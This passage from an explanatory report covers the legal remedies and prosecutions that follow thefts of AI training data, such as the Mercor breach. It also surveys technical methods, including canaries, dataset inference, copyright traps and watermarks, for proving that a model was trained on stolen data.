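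Prosecutors can avoid arguing about trade secrets by charging wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The charges against a Michigan man included hacking, identity theft and conspiracy to commit wire fraud (U.S. Secret Service, 2019). The first count in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yin Kecheng*, whose defendants include the Shanghai data broker Zhou Shuai, is a conspiracy involving hacking, identity theft and wire fraud.

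The two men arrested in Australia over the TeamPCP attacks face 14 charges, none of which is for selling a company's files as such. The list in Cyber Daily's *Busted! Alleged Aussie hackers linked to TeamPCP arrested in joint AFP-FBI-WAPF operation* (2026) shows what prosecutors used instead:

| Charge | Counts | Maximum for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing data without authorisation, with intent to commit a serious offence | 4 for each man | 5 years |
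| Possessing data with intent to commit a computer offence | 1 for each man | 3 years |
| Supplying data with intent to commit a computer offence | 1 for each man | 3 years |
| Refusing to give police access to devices | 1, for Thomson only | 10 years |
| Dealing with proceeds of crime worth A$100,000 or more | 1, for Thomson only | 20 years |

The supply offence is the closest to a ban on selling, but it covers data that helps somebody commit a computer crime, which fits stolen access keys well but not Mistral's fine-tuning code. The Australian Federal Police (2024) brought ten counts of this offence against a man over a tool for secretly controlling other people's computers. Australia's offence of stealing trade secrets, introduced in 2018, applies only to theft on behalf of a foreign government. Handling the money carries the longest possible sentence, so the case against a seller may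 depend on police finding out who paid.

A thief can get a long sentence when investigators find the buyer. Peter Williams, an Australian who ran a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for governments, pleaded guilty in Washington in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. He had sold parts of those tools to the Russian broker Sergey Zelenyuk for cryptocurrency, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years. Ding got a year less a day. Stolen hacking tools are more obviously dangerous than notes on data centres, but prosecutors in Williams' case could also show a customer and payments, which they could not do in Ding's.

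### Buyers

The 1996 act also makes it a crime to buy or possess a trade secret knowing that it was stolen, with the same maximum sentence of ten years. Anyone who buys from a leak site would find it hard to deny knowing, because the listing advertises the theft. A buyer who gets worthless files can still be guilty of an attempt. The defendants in *United States v. Hsu* (1998) were accused of trying to buy the process for making the cancer drug Taxol from an undercover FBI agent. A federal appeals court held that the government did not have to prove that the documents on offer contained real secrets.

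Owners can sue under a lower standard. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets them bring a civil case in US federal court against anyone who acquired the secret with "reason to know" that it was stolen. The EU Trade Secrets Directive, from the same year, has a similar test of whether the buyer ought to have known. A vendor might reword stolen tasks and sell them as its own. A developer that bought them at a suspiciously low price and never asked who wrote them could be liable under either law, even if nobody told it about the theft. Good data provenance, a record of where a dataset came from and what rights cover its use, therefore helps owners and gives honest buyers a defence.

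The claimant must show that it had a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant wrongly acquired, disclosed or used it. Reasonable measures need not be perfect, and a theft does not prove that they were inadequate. Courts look at things like confidentiality agreements, passwords and limits on who could see the files. A developer that shares material with a data vendor under a confidentiality agreement normally keeps its rights. It would have more trouble if the vendor kept the material in documents open to anyone with the link, as Scale AI did.

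Contractors who are suing Mercor could unintentionally help whoever bought its files. Lisa Gill, one of the plaintiffs, alleges that Mercor did not require a second login step, encrypt data, limit who could see it, watch for suspicious activity or change passwords regularly, according to ComplianceHub, a blog on regulatory compliance. If a court agreed, a buyer could argue that the files were never properly protected and so contained no trade secrets. That argument would be weaker against OpenAI or Meta, which presumably had contracts with Mercor requiring secrecy.

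Publication can destroy a trade secret. In 2004 a California appeals court threw out an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because copies had spread so widely that the method had probably ceased to be secret. A thief who releases stolen files remains liable, but people who use the material after it has become common knowledge may not be, which makes the threat of a free release more serious for the victim. Someone who waits for an auction to fail instead of bidding could save money and be in a better legal position, though downloading from a leak site in the first hours would still be risky.

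The hardest element to prove is that the defendant has the data or used it. xAI's suit against OpenAI failed because xAI could not connect OpenAI with what a former xAI engineer allegedly took. An owner whose case gets further can demand the defendant's internal messages, and some technical tests can help show that a model was trained on a given dataset.

### What a court can take from the buyer

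A judge can order the buyer to stop using the secret and return or destroy the files. It is harder to decide what to do about a model that has already learned from them. American courts often limit an injunction to the length of the buyer's "head start", the time it would have needed to develop the same thing lawfully. For ordinary coding tasks that a vendor sells to anyone, this might be a few weeks. It would be longer for exclusive medical or legal examples that take months to write and check.

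Money may be the better remedy, but American courts disagree about how to calculate it. One measure is what the thief or buyer saved by not doing the work. In *PPG Industries v. Jiangsu Tie Mao Glass* (2022), an appeals court upheld an award of about $26 million against a Chinese glassmaker, which was the costs it had avoided by using stolen plans, tripled under state law. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), another appeals court threw out a $285 million award for avoided costs under the 2016 act, partly because TriZetto could still use its secrets and the theft had not destroyed their value. A developer whose training data has been copied is in the same position as TriZetto. Half a year of Mercor's work might have cost $270 million, so the choice between these approaches could matter more than any other part of the case.

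The EU directive is more explicit about products, and lets a court order the recall or destruction of "infringing goods", meaning goods whose design, functioning or production significantly benefits from a stolen secret. A judge would have to decide whether a model offered over the internet counts as goods, and whether it benefited significantly from a few thousand stolen examples among millions. The court must also consider whether the remedy is proportionate, which would favour a payment over destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions to train. An innocent buyer who learns of the theft later can ask to pay compensation instead of facing recall or destruction.

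### Victims and researchers who buy

Security companies sometimes buy stolen data to find out who owns it, and victims sometimes buy back their own. The US Justice Department's cybersecurity unit published guidance for both in February 2020. The unit considers prosecution unlikely when a victim, or somebody acting with the victim's permission, buys the victim's own data. That assessment changes if the purchase turns out to include other people's data, as it almost certainly would with an archive like Mercor's. The department advises such a buyer to set the extra material aside without examining it and to tell law enforcement or the owner. It also warns that buying a trade secret known to belong to somebody else is risky, whatever the motive.

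OpenAI could therefore probably have authorised someone to buy back its own files from Lapsus$, but not to look through Anthropic's or Meta's in the same archive. Buyers also risk breaking US sanctions law, because sellers on criminal forums do not give their names and it can be unlawful to pay a sanctioned person or group even unknowingly. The department recommends that researchers contact the FBI beforehand, agree written rules with their lawyers and keep records of what they did.

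The guidance protects people who want to identify, return or secure the data they buy, but it doesn't help a developer that wants the data for training.

### Orders to delete data and models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has made several companies delete models as well as data. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had misled users about its face recognition and the deletion of their pictures. In a settlement announced in January 2021, it agreed to destroy those pictures and any models or algorithms it had developed with them. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to a similar order in 2022 over an app that had collected data from children without their parents' permission, and paid $1.5 million.

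Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the rule that wrongdoers must give up what they gained. It does not require measuring how much each record improved the model. However, the companies agreed to these orders in settlements, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed them. The companies had also gathered the data themselves by deceiving consumers or failing to inform them. A developer that bought stolen grading rules would have wronged a competitor, which is not the FTC's usual concern. If the developer had instead trained on the interview videos that Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Mercor, the FTC would have a better argument, because the people in the videos never agreed to that use.

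*Bartz v. Anthropic*, the case about pirated books, supports a different approach. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, the exception in US copyright law for certain unlicensed copying, because Anthropic used the books to teach the model to produce something new. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to keep as a permanent library. The judge treated this as a separate act, which fair use did not excuse whether or not the company later trained on a given book.

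Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to delete or change any model.

The reasoning would help the owner of a stolen dataset. A buyer could be liable for the copy on its servers even if training on it was fair use, and no one would have to prove what the model learned from it. But the owner would probably recover much less than the $1.5 billion, which reflected the threat of statutory damages. In the US, these can reach $150,000 per work for wilful copying without proof of any loss. An owner can claim them only if it registered the copyright in time, and developers have little reason to register confidential examples. Even with registration, a court might count a whole dataset as a single work. A trade-secret claim, which has no fair use exception, is likely to be stronger for most training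 data.

The settlement also shows the limits of a late deletion order. Thirteen months passed between the filing of the suit and the settlement, long enough for a developer to replace its models. Deleting the files stops the developer from training on them again, but its newer models may already have learned from the earlier ones through distillation.

### Holders who lose the data

Data breach laws protect people whose personal details are stolen, but mostly don't cover the loss of business secrets. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must report a breach of personal data to its regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A company that only stores or processes data for another, as Fireworks AI did for Notion, must tell its customer without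 undue delay. Fines for breaking these rules, or for inadequate security, can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mercor may have had these duties because it also hires workers in the EU and UK, according to ClaimsHero, which recruits people to bring claims against the company.

All 50 US states have breach notification laws. Since January 2026, California has generally required companies to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, with extra time to establish its scope or help a police investigation. Mercor confirmed its breach on 31 March and dated its notification letter 25 June, 86 days later. That delay was lawful only if an exception applied, and examining four terabytes of mixed files could well take that long. On 9 April, Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), a notice from a law firm looking for clients, stated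 that Mercor had not yet reported the attack to state attorneys general.

These laws would not have required Mercor to tell anyone that a thief had copied a set of expert-written legal answers. Its customers have to rely on their contracts, and any claims they have made are private.

### The Mercor lawsuits

The first contractors sued the day after Mercor confirmed the breach. HR Dive counted at least four class actions in federal court in Northern California in April, and by the end of the month there were at least seven in all. The claims include negligence, breach of implied contract, unjust enrichment, and violations of privacy and of California's unfair competition law, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*.

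| Suit | Defendants | Main allegations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gill, Deboni and Esson, three suits filed in California on 1 April | Mercor | Inadequate security; Gill's class would include more than 40,000 people |
| White and Beltran, in Texas, amended on 5 April | Mercor, LiteLLM's maker, the compliance company Delve and up to ten unnamed AI companies | Inadequate security, false security certificates and use of contractors' data to train models |
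| Ananthula, filed in California on 21 April | Mercor and others | Inadequate security and misuse of background checks |

The Texas suit contains the broadest allegations. LiteLLM had obtained certificates through Delve showing that it met recognised security standards, and the plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports for its customers. They also allege that software on contractors' computers took screenshots, which sometimes showed other companies' code and confidential documents, and that Mercor passed these to AI developers for training. If so, the developers could have acquired other companies' trade secrets from their own vendor without any hacking. The plaintiffs have not named the developers, and ComplianceHub notes that the allegations are unproven. Mercor was not a Delve customer, so the plaintiffs have to argue that it was harmed, or was careless,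 in relying on LiteLLM's certificates.

Another theory relies on a 2020 Illinois law that requires employers to get consent before using AI to analyse a video interview, and to follow rules on deleting the recording. Bloomberg Law described a suit by five workers and applicants under this law, which appeared to be only the second federal case to use it. Thieves could not have taken recordings that Mercor had deleted in time. The claim also has an advantage over negligence, because a holder that kept videos too long is at fault even if its security was good.

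No court seems to have ruled yet on whether the breach suits can go ahead. Two obstacles may stop many of them, and the first is arbitration. Mercor's agreement with its workers sends disputes to private arbitration, according to ClaimsHero, which is therefore bringing contractors' claims individually, in a mass arbitration campaign, instead of as a class action. In June 2026 Mercor asked a Texas judge to send a separate dispute about whether its contractors are really employees to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). In January 2025 the Northern California court sent claims over a leak of data on 75,000 Tesla workers to arbitration because of a clause in the company's contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Breach Litigation Over Staff Data Leak Sent to Arbitration* (2025). Applicants who never worked for Mercor may have signed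 different terms.

The plaintiffs must also show that the breach harmed them, and judges have differed on what is enough. In July 2026 a Michigan judge permanently dismissed a case in which patients complained of more spam calls, according to Law360's *Healthcare Analytics Co. Beats Data Breach Suit, For Good*. In September a Maryland judge let a case against Under Armour continue because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged harm such as identity theft, according to Law360's *Under Armour Can't Duck Suit Alleging Massive Data Breach*. Mercor has found no evidence of fraud with the stolen data, which helps its defense for now, but some claims may get stronger because stolen identity documents can lead to fraud years later.

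Courts have allowed claims over supply-chain attacks. After hackers used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit in 2023, a judge let much of the combined case against the companies involved proceed but dismissed the invasion of privacy claims, according to Bloomberg Law. Being one of thousands of victims is therefore not a complete defence for Mercor. Salesforce, whose customers lost data to hackers, has asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss a similar case, with a hearing set for 29 October 2026, according to the court's *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation*. A ruling there could affect the claims against LiteLLM's maker, since both cases concern a supplier's responsibility to people who were never its customers.

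Even a successful class action may cost Mercor little. ComplianceHub cites a survey of data breaches between 2018 and 2021 in which settlements typically came to $1 to $5 per person. For 40,000 people that is $40,000 to $200,000, less than two hours of Mercor's revenue in early 2026. Facial recordings and Social Security numbers should push the figure up. California residents can also claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving any loss, if poor security let a thief take certain unencrypted data. Losing Meta as a customer has almost certainly cost Mercor more than the lawsuits will.

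### Security duties in AI law

Newer laws impose security duties directly on AI developers, but they mainly protect model weights. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical equipment it depends on. The duty has applied since August 2025, and under the act's timetable the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A voluntary code of practice describes what adequate security involves and focuses on unreleased weights.

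California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law sets no minimum standard, so a company that accurately describes weak protection would comply. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so most thefts would not count.

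Neither law imposes a comparable duty to protect training data, and neither covers vendors such as Mercor, which do not develop frontier models, even though thieves often get data through vendors. Legislators had some reason to treat weights differently, because stolen weights could give anyone a dangerous model immediately, while stolen examples on contract law would mostly hurt a competitor. But vendors also hold examples and graders for biology or hacking, which might be easier to steal from them than from the developer.

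### Sellers without names and buyers abroad

The law mostly reaches people who are easy to find. Mercor has an address and a bank account, but the sellers use aliases, and many live in countries that do not extradite to the United States. Rustam Gallyamov, whom US prosecutors accuse of leading the group behind the Qakbot malware, was believed to be in Russia when they announced the charges. The US Department of Justice still filed a claim for more than $24 million in cryptocurrency that it had seized from him. Seizures can hurt a group that depends on payments, but they do little for a company whose files have already been copied.

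In the TeamPCP case, police began investigating in April 2026, after security companies shared their findings, and made arrests in August. The suspects lived in Australia, an ally with a long record of cooperation with the FBI, and had left clues to their names. A careful seller in Moscow would have been much harder to catch. But the groups work with partners in several countries, so one careless member can expose the rest.

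Foreign buyers are easier to reach if they want to do business in the West. The US trade-secrets acts apply to conduct abroad when an act furthering the offence takes place in the United States. In 2024 an appeals court relied on this in a case against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker whose engineers had brought thousands of files with them from Motorola. Because Hytera had marketed the resulting radios at American trade shows, the court allowed damages of more than $400 million on its worldwide sales. Hytera also later pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy. A Chinese AI developer that trained on stolen data and then sold its model to American customers could face a similar claim.

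Many Chinese developers release their weights for free, so there may be no sales to count and no shipment to stop at a border. Thousands of American and European companies might be using such a model before anyone showed that it was trained on stolen data. Once the data's owner warned them, they could no longer claim they had no reason to know. A judge would have to decide whether to make them replace software they had adopted in good faith, and the EU directive's option of paying compensation instead seems the most likely outcome.

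## Tracing a stolen dataset into a trained model

An owner can rarely see a rival's training data but can usually query the rival's model. The model's outputs may provide the kind of link to a theft that xAI could not show in its suit against OpenAI. How much they reveal depends largely on what the owner did to the data before the theft.

### Provenance records

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different code, so a matching hash shows that a copy is exact. A digital signature shows who vouched for a file, and a lineage log lists where the data came from and who changed it. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends keeping the hashes, signatures and logs in a signed database that people can add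 to but not secretly rewrite. Anyone who revises a dataset signs the new version. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run and aborts the run if the check fails.

The agencies were mainly worried about tampering. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and someone who buys expired addresses can change what downloaders receive, in some cases for as little as $60. A hash check at download catches this, but it doesn't help against theft, because a stolen copy is identical to the original and passes the check.

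Provenance records are more useful to honest companies, which can use them to answer an accusation. The NSA and its partners also advise buyers to consider demanding a formal certificate that a supplier's data contains no "known compromised data". They meant malicious or inaccurate material, but a contract could extend the promise to stolen material. An owner could also give vendors hashes of its stolen examples so that they could check new purchases without seeing the examples, but a thief could defeat this check by adding one space to each example.

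Most thieves could copy the text and leave the log behind, because the log usually sits in a separate database and training works just as well without it. A dishonest seller can also write and sign a new log, since a signature proves who signed it, not whether its contents are true. The trained model's weights contain no trace of these records.

### Why a good guess is not proof

The oldest way to look for traces in the model itself is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how a target model's predictions differ between records it was trained on and records it was not. They tested this on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, using data that included hospital discharge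 records. They were studying a privacy risk, since showing that someone's record was in a hospital dataset reveals that the person was a patient. Data owners later used the same idea to accuse developers of training on their data. For language models, most versions of the test rely on the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, which tends to be lower for texts in its training data.

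Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such tests cannot settle an accusation. A model's low loss on a text is evidence that it was trained on that text only if a model that never saw the text would rarely have a loss that low. To measure how rarely, the owner would have to train many models the same way as the suspect's, but without the disputed data. The owner does not know what else the suspect trained on or how, and could not afford the training. So nobody can calculate the false-positive rate, which is how often the test would give a positive result for a model that was never trained on the data.

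Owners usually try to estimate how often a test would accuse an innocent developer by running it on other texts that the model cannot have seen. This estimate can be wrong. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain text would still predict it well, but none would predict the comparison texts well. The owner would see no false alarms among the comparison texts and conclude that the test was reliable, although it would accuse an innocent developer half the time.

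The choice of comparison texts also distorts results in practice. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) examined a well-regarded test on Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. The paper scored the test by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The test scored about 0.7 when the training texts were older Wikipedia articles and the unseen ones dated from 2023 or later, but about 0.5 when both groups came from the same period. When the researchers replaced the older articles with others of the same age that the models had never trained on, the score returned to 0.7, which showed that the test had been detecting the age of the articles.

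Using texts from just before and just after a model's cutoff date reduces this problem, but it limits the owner to testing a few weeks of data, which the developer may not have collected. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagined an auditor presenting a membership test to a judge. The accused company responds by running the same test on similar records it never used, and the test flags many of those too.

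### Random canaries

Canaries answer this objection because the owner chooses them at random. Dragos' decoys had shown that somebody was reading prompts, whereas a canary in training data is meant to leave a trace in the model. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed the method in *The Secret Sharer* to help companies check whether their own models were memorising private data. In one experiment, they added a single sentence containing a made-up social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on it. When they gave the model the sentence and the first few digits, it completed the number.

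Most memorisation is fainter than that, so Carlini and colleagues devised a score for it. They drew a nine-digit number at random, planted it in the sentence "The random number is 281265017", and then measured how likely the trained model considered each of the billion numbers that could have filled the gap. The planted number's rank in that list gives its exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted string).

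The planted number ranked first out of a billion, so its exposure was about 30, the maximum for a list of that size. A string the model has never seen usually has an exposure of around 1. Each additional point halves the chance of ranking that high by coincidence, so an exposure of 10 corresponds to a chance of roughly one in a thousand and 20 to one in a million.

Zhang and colleagues showed why this works as proof. Suppose an owner draws one string at random from a list of 1,000, plants it in a dataset and keeps the whole list secret. Years later it has a suspect model score all 1,000 strings. If the model never trained on the planted one, nothing connects the model with the draw, and the planted string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it comes first is

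1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001.

The chance that it lands in the top 10 is 0.01. Weak results add up, provided that the owner draws each string separately. If three strings from three such lists all land in the top 10, the chance of a coincidence is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. The owner needs to know nothing about how the suspect trained its model. The model may even have an odd preference for one of the strings, because the owner had only a one-in-1,000 chance of drawing that one.

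The calculation holds only if the string is meaningless, so that nobody quotes it and it does not reach the model by another route. The owner must also decide beforehand what rank counts as a match, and be able to prove that it did not choose the string after seeing the results. Provenance records can help prove this, because an owner can deposit a signed and dated hash of the list and the draw before the data leaves its hands.

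An owner who tests many models needs a stricter threshold. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, testing 50 models that were not trained on the dataset gives about a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one. The three-string test lowers that chance to one in 20,000.

Even a clear match shows only that the string was in the training data, not how it got there. The developer's web crawler might have collected the files after thieves published them. A vendor might have sold the same examples to both companies, or the developer might have started from an open-weight model that somebody else trained on the data. The owner would still need purchase records, messages or witnesses to show that the developer knew about the theft.

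The biggest practical problem is that large models barely memorise rare strings. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing sentences in emails, by planting canaries in training data of about a billion word sequences. A canary that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, and one that appeared once showed no sign of memorisation.

### Radioactive data

In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) marked images by slightly altering their pixels. For each category of pictures, they chose a random direction in the space of features that a neural network uses to tell pictures apart, then altered the pixels so that every marked picture moved a little in that direction. A network trained on those pictures learns weights that align with the same direction. Any other network would align with it only by chance, and the probability of a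 given degree of chance alignment can be calculated from geometry.

The researchers tested the marking method on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs. Marking only 1 percent of the training pictures hardly changed the network's accuracy. It still produced a test result that a network trained without marked pictures would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of producing. The test found no significant sign of the marks in two existing networks that had been trained without them.

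These results required access to the weights. When the researchers could see only the network's loss, they needed to mark about 20 percent of the pictures. The marks could also be detected in a model distilled from the first one when at least 2 percent of the original pictures were marked.

Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed that the person training the network did not know about the marks, and acknowledged that someone who looked for them would probably find the direction. Writers also cannot adjust a sentence as finely as a pixel, and most of the valuable material in the recent thefts was text or code.

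### Dataset inference

Owners who planted no markers in their data before a theft have to rely on the data itself. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) reasoned that a test barely better than guessing on one example can be convincing on many. An image classifier tends to be more certain about the images it trained on. To measure this without looking inside the model, they added increasing random noise to an image and counted the steps until the model changed its answer. Training images took more steps on average. By combining results from 50 images, an owner could claim with more than 99 percent confidence that somebody had copied its model or data.

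Dataset inference can lead an owner to accuse the wrong company. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes an experiment that split a standard set of small photographs into random halves and trained a separate model on each. Dataset inference flagged the second model as stolen, although the two models shared no training pictures. The paper warns that the same error could occur when one vendor creates different datasets for two companies. The main AI developers are in a similar situation because they buy from the same few vendors.

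In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) confirmed the false alarms and found that a thief could evade the test by training on deliberately distorted examples as well as the stolen ones. This lowered the model's accuracy by about 6 to 13 percentage points. Few buyers would accept that loss, since they want the data to make their model better.

In 2024 Maini and colleagues adapted dataset inference to language models. The owner supplies texts that the suspect may have used and similar unreleased texts, such as unpublished drafts. The researchers ran several membership tests on half of each group to find the combination that best separated the two groups. They then applied that combination to the other half and checked whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. With only 1,000 texts, the method distinguished training text from unseen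 text in every part of the Pile, the public collection used to train the Pythia models. It raised no false alarms when both groups were unseen text.

The test raised no false alarms across about 20 parts of the collection, but with so few parts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. The test's threshold was a probability below 0.1, so a result could count as positive even if it would arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

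The comparison texts also matter. Zhang and colleagues object that a published book differs from its drafts and that other people write about the published version. If J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list, a model that was never trained on the books would still assign that name a higher probability than the discarded ones, because the web is full of articles about him.

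This objection is much weaker for data that the owner never published, and an owner can address most of what remains of it. Before delivering 10,000 expert-written examples, a vendor could withhold 1,000 of them at random and store them elsewhere. A model trained only on similar work from the same vendor should predict both groups equally well, while a model trained on the delivered examples should predict those better. The withheld examples would cost money to produce, but the vendor could sell them later if it gave up the test.

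### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to include fictitious streets to catch competitors who copied their maps. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to text by inserting invented passages into several thousand public-domain books. Their partners included the books in the training data for CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on three trillion tokens. Existing tests could barely detect whether the model had trained on a given book.

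Traps helped only when repeated many times. A passage repeated 100 times left no detectable trace. A 100-token passage repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of about 0.75, and passages made of unlikely words were easier to detect. But those 1,000 copies total 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average book in the collection, so adding them would have roughly doubled the length of an average book.

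An AUC of 0.75 is too low to justify accusing anyone over one book, but an owner with many books can gather much stronger evidence. Suppose the owner writes 100 pairs of traps and tosses a coin to decide which trap in each pair to plant. If the model later assigns a higher probability to the planted trap in at least 75 pairs, the chance of that happening by coincidence is about one in 3.5 million.

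Repeated traps can be lost when developers remove duplicates, which waste computing and make models worse. Many of their programs delete any passage of 50 tokens or more that appears twice. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) avoided this by making every copy slightly different, spreading the changes evenly so that no two copies shared a run of 50 tokens. They placed ten copies of each 100-token trap in a book and trained CroissantLLM further on 100 such books. The AUC was 0.90 with identical copies and 0.87 with four tokens changed in each copy. Even with 32 tokens changed, it was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a trap that appeared only once.

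Ten copies left a stronger trace here than 1,000 did in the earlier experiment, because this one fine-tuned a model on a small collection instead of training one from scratch on trillions of tokens. The comparison is rough, since the settings differed and the learning rate strongly affects how much a model memorises. Still, the result is encouraging for owners of expert-written examples, which buyers would normally use for fine-tuning.

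### Newer methods, 2025 and 2026

Most methods described so far need the probabilities a model assigns to words, which many commercial services do not reveal. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) presents CatShift, which works on models that return only text. The tester briefly fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the disputed dataset and checks how its answers change. The answers tend to change more if the model was already trained on the data, because fine-tuning restores what it had partly forgotten. On a small Pythia model, CatShift scored 0.98 out of 1, against 0.79 for the 2024 version of dataset inference. The tester must be able to fine-tune the model, which only some companies offer as a paid service.

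Watermarking a text leaves a pattern that can show up in the ordinary answers of a model trained on it. As a program writes the text, it uses a secret key to favour some words at each point. Readers do not notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words and calculate how unlikely the total would be by chance. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment that used Llama 2 to write watermarked questions and answers, mixed them with unmarked ones in shares from 0 to 100 percent, and trained another model on each mixture. The pattern passed into the new model. Zhang and colleagues write that such tests can detect watermarked training text with high confidence when it makes up as little as 5 percent of the total.

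If a buyer mixed 2,000 stolen examples into 100,000 of its own, the stolen examples would make up about 2 percent of the training data. Another difficulty is that this watermark works on text a model writes, while buyers of expert data pay for text that people wrote. A vendor could mark the experts' answers by having a model reword them, but the rewording might introduce errors.

*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) reports a method for marking existing datasets that guarantees a maximum false-positive rate without access to the suspect model's weights. It reliably detected fine-tuning on marked data in experiments with four models and three benchmark datasets. The signal could survive light editing and mixing with unmarked training data, and the marked tests remained usable. This makes the method one of the more promising options for owners of secret test sets.

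Other researchers have planted marks in a dataset that make a model trained on it give a recognisable reply to certain prompts. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists invisible characters and pairs of cues and replies among these marks, which the owner checks for by prompting the model. This method suits models that return only text, but routine text cleaning can remove invisible characters.

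The position of a mark can matter as much as its type. In fine-tuning, developers often train the model to predict only the answers, not the questions, so a string hidden in a question may leave little trace. An owner would probably do best to put it in the answer. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) studies how training only on answers affects memorisation. It adds secret codes to fine-tuning examples and compares the likelihood the model gives the true code with the likelihood it gives the alternatives. This can show that the model gives the true code a slightly higher likelihood, even when it never writes the code out.

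Marks can also help identify who leaked a dataset. *From Compression to Accountability* (2026) proposes giving each recipient a separately marked copy of a small synthetic dataset that stands in for a much larger one. The same test for unauthorised training works on every copy, and each copy's mark also identifies its recipient. A vendor selling the same tasks to five developers could use this principle to find out whose copy had leaked, but it would need a sixth mark on its own copy to trace a theft from its storage.

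*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) is about showing that a model did not train on a dataset, which would help a falsely accused developer. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) aims to infer a dataset's use without comparison texts the model has not seen or extra models trained for comparison, both of which are hard for an owner to obtain.

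*The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which covers identifying copied models rather than datasets, describes a detector that raised no false alarms in 100 trials. At 95 percent confidence, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. The paper therefore requires at least 22 matches in 100 responses, rather than treating a single match as proof.

### What a careful buyer could remove

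Buyers clean data even when they are not hiding anything, and a buyer of stolen files has reason to do more.

| Method | Removal of duplicates | Rewording or editing | Small share of the training data | Model that returns only text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random canary | A single copy survives, but leaves the weakest trace | Rewording removes it | No trace at one in a billion | Works only if the model writes the string out |
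| Radioactive images | Little effect, since the pictures differ | Survives cropping, but probably not a search for the marks | 1 percent is enough with the weights, about 20 percent with only the loss | Does not apply |
| Dataset inference | Little effect | Rewording can defeat it | Demonstrated on large parts of a public collection | Needs CatShift and the right to fine-tune |
| Copyright traps | Removes exact copies but can miss varied ones | Rewording removes them | Needed 1,000 copies in a very large training run | Needs the model's probabilities |
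| Text watermark | Little effect | Rewording weakens it | About 5 percent | Works in principle, by counting words in its answers |

Rewording the data is the most serious threat to tracing it. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) explains that tests for unauthorised use work when the owner queries the model with the same texts it trained on. If the developer trained on reworded versions, the model may have memorised those instead, and the owner does not know their wording. Rewording is also cheap. At $15 per million tokens, the output for 10,000 rewritten examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost $150. An invented fact planted in the data, such as a fictitious court case in a set of legal examples, would survive rewording better than a random string. But any model that the owner or a paying customer trained on the data would learn it too.

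Access to the model is often less of an obstacle. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as many Chinese developers do, anyone can calculate a canary's exposure without permission. For a closed model, the dataset's owner may need a court order to get access.

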